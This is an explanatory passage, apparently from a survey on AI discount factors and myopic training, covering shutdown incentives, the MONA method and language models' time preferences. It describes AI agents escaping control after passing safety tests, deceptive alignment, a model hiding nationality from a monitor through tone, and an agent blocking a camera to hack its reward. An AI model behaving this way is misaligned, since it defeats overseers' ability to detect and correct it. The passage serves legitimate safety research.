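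Thornley has also explored a way to keep agents patient without giving them a reason to avoid shutdown. The agent has preferences only between runs of the same length, so it can plan carefully within a run but has no preference about how long the run lasts. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid worlds to behave this way by making them choose at random between shorter and longer runs. Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up useful work. If a short run collects 1 coin and a long run collects 100, an agent that chooses each half the time averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent collects 100.

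In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue for legal limits on long-term planning agents, which choose plans according to how well they serve a goal over a long time horizon. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind might recognize a safety test and behave well until it could escape control, so testing it could be either dangerous or uninformative. They conclude that developers should not be allowed to build such agents, and that regulators should monitor the resources needed to make them.

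A rule like this needs a definition of "a long time". An agent that acts ten times per second with γ = 0.999 has an effective horizon of 100 seconds, but it can take 1,000 actions in that time, which might be enough to copy itself to another server. A limit of one hour would allow 36,000 actions. The horizon's length in seconds therefore matters less than what the agent can do in that time.

### What a myopic agent gives up

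A strictly myopic agent, with γ = 0, would not give up any reward now to keep receiving reward later. But it would also reject every investment that reduces its immediate reward, however large the later benefit. The bus manager with γ = 0 never replaces a worn engine, and a research agent would never run an experiment that delayed its next result. Thornley expects such agents to be of little use because each action starts a new step, so an agent that acts often would ignore everything beyond the next moment and would seem to observers to be "flailing wildly".

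Designers can make a myopic agent more useful by building the long-term benefits into its immediate reward, as in MONA, where an overseer judges each step. But that reward can also bring back the incentive to resist shutdown. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that for any reward function and any γ strictly between 0 and 1, we can pick any other γ in that range and find a reward function that makes exactly the same policies optimal.

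Pitis's formula for rewards with a fixed γ shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent gets a reward of −5 for resisting shutdown and 1 for each later step. At γ = 0.9, resisting is worth 9 − 5 = 4. At γ = 0.1, the agent would not resist. But if the designer changes the rewards to 3 for resisting and 9 for each later step, resisting is again worth 4 even at this γ, because the agent is now rewarded immediately for staying on.

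## Does the training horizon decide how far ahead a trained system looks?

The discount factor and the end of the episode decide which later rewards count when training adjusts a system. They don't directly set how far ahead the system plans afterwards, or which future outcomes it favours. It helps to separate three horizons:

- The credit horizon is the time over which later rewards count towards an action during training. At γ = 0 it is a single step.
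- The planning horizon is how far ahead the trained system works out the consequences of its actions.
- The preference horizon is how far into the future its goals extend.

Suppose a shop trains a system to recommend stock orders. Each recommendation is a separate episode, and the only reward is a manager's rating, so the credit horizon is one step. If the manager gives high ratings to orders that suit the next three months' demand, the system has to forecast three months ahead to earn them. Its preference horizon could be shorter or longer than three months. It might favour only a high rating today, or it might favour keeping the shop profitable indefinitely.

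*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models trained only to predict the next token can write coherent paragraphs. This is a familiar example of a system planning further ahead than its training assigns credit.

### Goals that outlast the episode

If both goals in the shop example lead to the same recommendations during training, they earn the same ratings, so the ratings don't favour either. But suppose the system could accept a rating of 6 instead of 8 today to secure a bigger budget next month. A system that favours long-run profit might do so, and training would discourage it. A short credit horizon therefore works against long-term goals only where pursuing them reduces reward within the episode.

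Even this pressure can fail if the system understands that it is being trained. It could earn high ratings so that training does not change its long-run goal. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, describes myopic training as only a partial countermeasure.

The training γ also matters less if the system doesn't seek reward. A system that tries to maximize its reward signal has some reason to weigh rewards as training did, but one that cares about something else, such as whether a shop is profitable, does not. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another.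 Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, Van der Weij and colleagues (2026) predict that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. But even a reward-seeking system might care about rewards in later episodes.

### Learners that look ahead at γ = 0

The process around a learning algorithm can reward foresight even when the algorithm itself has γ = 0. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1.

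| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates receives a reward of 0 per step, and one that always defects receives −0.5. Cooperating is worthwhile for any γ above 0.5. At γ = 0 the agent should defect, because defecting always gives 0.5 more reward in the current step.

A standard algorithm with γ = 0 learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still had γ = 0, but large populations often learned to cooperate. Learners were ranked by their reward in the last step before each replacement, and earlier cooperation raised that reward. More frequent replacement made cooperation more common.

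Q-learning sometimes learned to cooperate without any selection between learners. In three of five runs at γ = 0, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time because of a misleading correlation in its experience. Most of its cooperative moves followed other cooperative moves and earned 0, while most of its defections followed defections and earned −0.5. Cooperation could therefore look as good as defection, even though switching to defection would have raised the immediate reward.

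As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner received the benefit of its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to near the original level in most cases, though it still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners. The remedy did not work in a simulated news service, where a recommender tried to predict what users would click. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further.

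These experiments concern effects that carry over between time steps, but selection can also favor effects that carry over between episodes. Suppose a developer trains several versions of a chatbot on single replies, then keeps the one that retains the most subscribers over three months. That choice favors long-term effects on users that the reward for any single episode did not include.

### How MONA works

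MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) deliberately uses a short credit horizon and gets its foresight from an overseer. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps.

When it scores an action, MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's approval:

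score of an action = immediate reward + approval.

The approval is a forecast of how useful the action will be. It can come from a person, a hand-written rule or another model, but it must not depend on observing what the action leads to. The system can then learn a long plan one step at a time, if the overseer sees why each step helps.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns up to 0.1 for correct tests and up to 1 for a program that passes them. If the model writes thorough tests, its program passes 60% of them. If it writes trivial but correct tests, its program passes them all. Without discounting, ordinary training credits the first step with 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for thorough tests and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits the first step with 0.1 in both cases. This removes the incentive to make the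 tests easier, but the model has an incentive to make them thorough only if the overseer also rewards thoroughness.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In each comparison, both methods received the same rewards but differed in how far back training carried those rewards.

The first environment was close to the example above. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a solution. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Over ten runs per method, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA, but the resulting programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The ordinarily trained model had learned to write tests that were easy to pass, for instance by giving them all the same correct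 output. The prompt made the starting model artificially weak by telling it to be a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve.

In the second environment, a model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, where the monitor detected almost none of it. For example, the model described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably but questioned the same finances when the applicant was English.

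To check that nationality was influencing the decisions, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, and the MONA model's did not change. MONA's decisions were about as accurate as possible without using nationality. The result didn't depend much on the monitor. When the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, the ordinarily trained model still hid the information.

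The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid with two boxes and a hole. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1 point, and each step subtracted 0.01. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box entering the hole, so the intended behaviour was to deliver one box. The agent could deliver both boxes and score twice by blocking the camera's view with one of them. A planner with MONA's one-step horizon delivered a single box, while planners with longer horizons learned to block the camera.

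Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on this task. Heath reports the results from their released data and adds a small follow-up experiment:

| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

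The approval in the second row came from a policy already known to behave well. A real overseer would have to estimate which actions are useful, so Heath trained simple classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The agent stopped hacking but rarely completed the task. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to hack. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of Heath's settings had a single run. Longer training might restore the intended behaviour or bring the hacking back.

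### The overseer decides how far MONA looks

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA, despite its short credit horizon, finds the policy with the highest long-run reward if the approval equals the value of acting optimally from the next state onward. This resembles Pitis's construction, in which a suitable reward makes the same policy optimal even at γ = 0. But if the original reward favours hacking, such approval does too. In Camera Dropbox, it would reward the agent for blocking the camera. MONA's safety therefore depends on where the approval comes from as well as on the credit horizon.

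An experiment with the loan task confirmed this. Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model finish each episode and used the resulting score as the approval, instead of asking an overseer for a forecast. The model being trained still had a one-step horizon, but it again learned to hide nationality in its summaries because the fixed copy responded to their tone. A prediction market could have the same flaw if traders noticed the hidden signal and bet on a high score.

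In Camera Dropbox, the team also tried noisy approval. With more noise, the agent needed a longer optimization horizon to complete the task, but too long a horizon led to hacking. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good results without hacking. To limit the horizon, they prefer a strict cut-off to a lower γ, which would still count distant rewards.

MONA's main drawback is that it rules out good plans the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, and an overseer who agreed would have discouraged it. MONA can still improve on imitation. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from the next state, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert.

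Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control states or rewards after the current step, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. An agent might push a box in front of the camera for some harmless reason and then find that hacking brings immediate reward. A longer horizon can also reduce total reward. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

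MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. It could also mislead the overseer about how useful an action is. Developers must therefore choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still monitor and correct them. They argued for studying it before systems became much more capable.

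### Time preferences in language models

Developers usually train language models with γ = 1 over a single answer or task, but the models will also choose between payments due months or years later. The training γ does not determine those choices. A model that picks $100 next year over $80 today receives neither, so its answer is weak evidence about what it would pursue as an agent. Such tests can still show whether a model chooses consistently over time.

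Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, gave models released between May 2024 and November 2025 a broad set of choices between money now and more money later. They scored each model's patience, its consistency, and its competence at a similar task with one clear objective. Most of the recent models scored well on consistency and competence. Rewording the prompt in 36 ways made little difference to the patience scores. This suggests that the models answer these questions in a stable way, but it doesn't show that they would be equally patient in other settings. Fish and colleagues checked whether results carried over to another domain only for their test of efficiency and equality, not for the patience test.

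Direct instructions can have a much larger effect than rewording. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, September 2025) tested 12 models on lists of eight choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model gave the number of the first question where it would choose the later payment. Mazyaki and colleagues used this answer to infer a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95, then compared results from prompts telling the model to be future-oriented or present-oriented.

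Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini clearly followed these instructions. Some other models, including GPT-4o, moved in the wrong direction, and Grok-3 gave the same answer every time. Even for the two responsive models, the measured discount factor depended heavily on the role in the prompt. Both became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient in an imagined disaster.

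The test could not detect very patient models. Indifference between 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks implies a four-week discount factor of 0.95, which compounds to only about 0.51 over a year. Asking for a single switching point also assumes that the model's separate choices would have been consistent.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, January 2026) varied both the delay and the extra money for waiting. The small model Qwen3-4B required less extra money for longer delays than for shorter ones. Under both exponential and hyperbolic discounting, someone who needs 10% more to wait one month should need more than 10% to wait six, so no ordinary discount factor describes Qwen3-4B's choices. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern, though it discounted short delays only weakly.

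In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (June 2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues looked for the source of such choices in another version of Qwen3-4B, which answers without a separate thinking stage. They copied internal activity from one prompt's run into another's to see which parts of the network changed the choice. This and three other methods pointed to layers 17–35. A simple classifier using the activity in layer 26 could tell short-term from long-term answers with 99.2% accuracy.

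Adding a fixed pattern of activity to layer 22 raised the relative odds of long-term answers by a factor of about 3.4. The same intervention worked poorly at layer 26, where the classifier had been most accurate, so being able to read a preference in a layer doesn't mean that changing the layer will change behaviour. Stronger interventions made the model's writing worse. The same part of the network also carried information about whether a chain of reasoning was reliable, so it isn't dedicated to time preferences.

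Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that, on a standard questionnaire about money, people discounted future payments three to eight times as steeply as the language models did. The discount rate k was about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for the models. In the usual hyperbolic formula, a payment t days away has a weight of 1/(1+kt), so its value halves after about 77 days for people and more than 200 days for the models. When asked to reason step by step, the 4B model became more biased towards the present and an 8B model became more patient.

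The 4B model's patient answers did not show that it could plan for a deadline. In 960 investment prompts, Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave it a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the first option could pay out in time, but the model chose the second 47–53% of the time. Its answers depended largely on the order of the options, and raising the later payment from $100,000 to $500,000 had almost no effect. Among 29 other models, only leading commercial ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, chose correctly 95–100% of the time. Some smaller Claude models reached this accuracy with a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.
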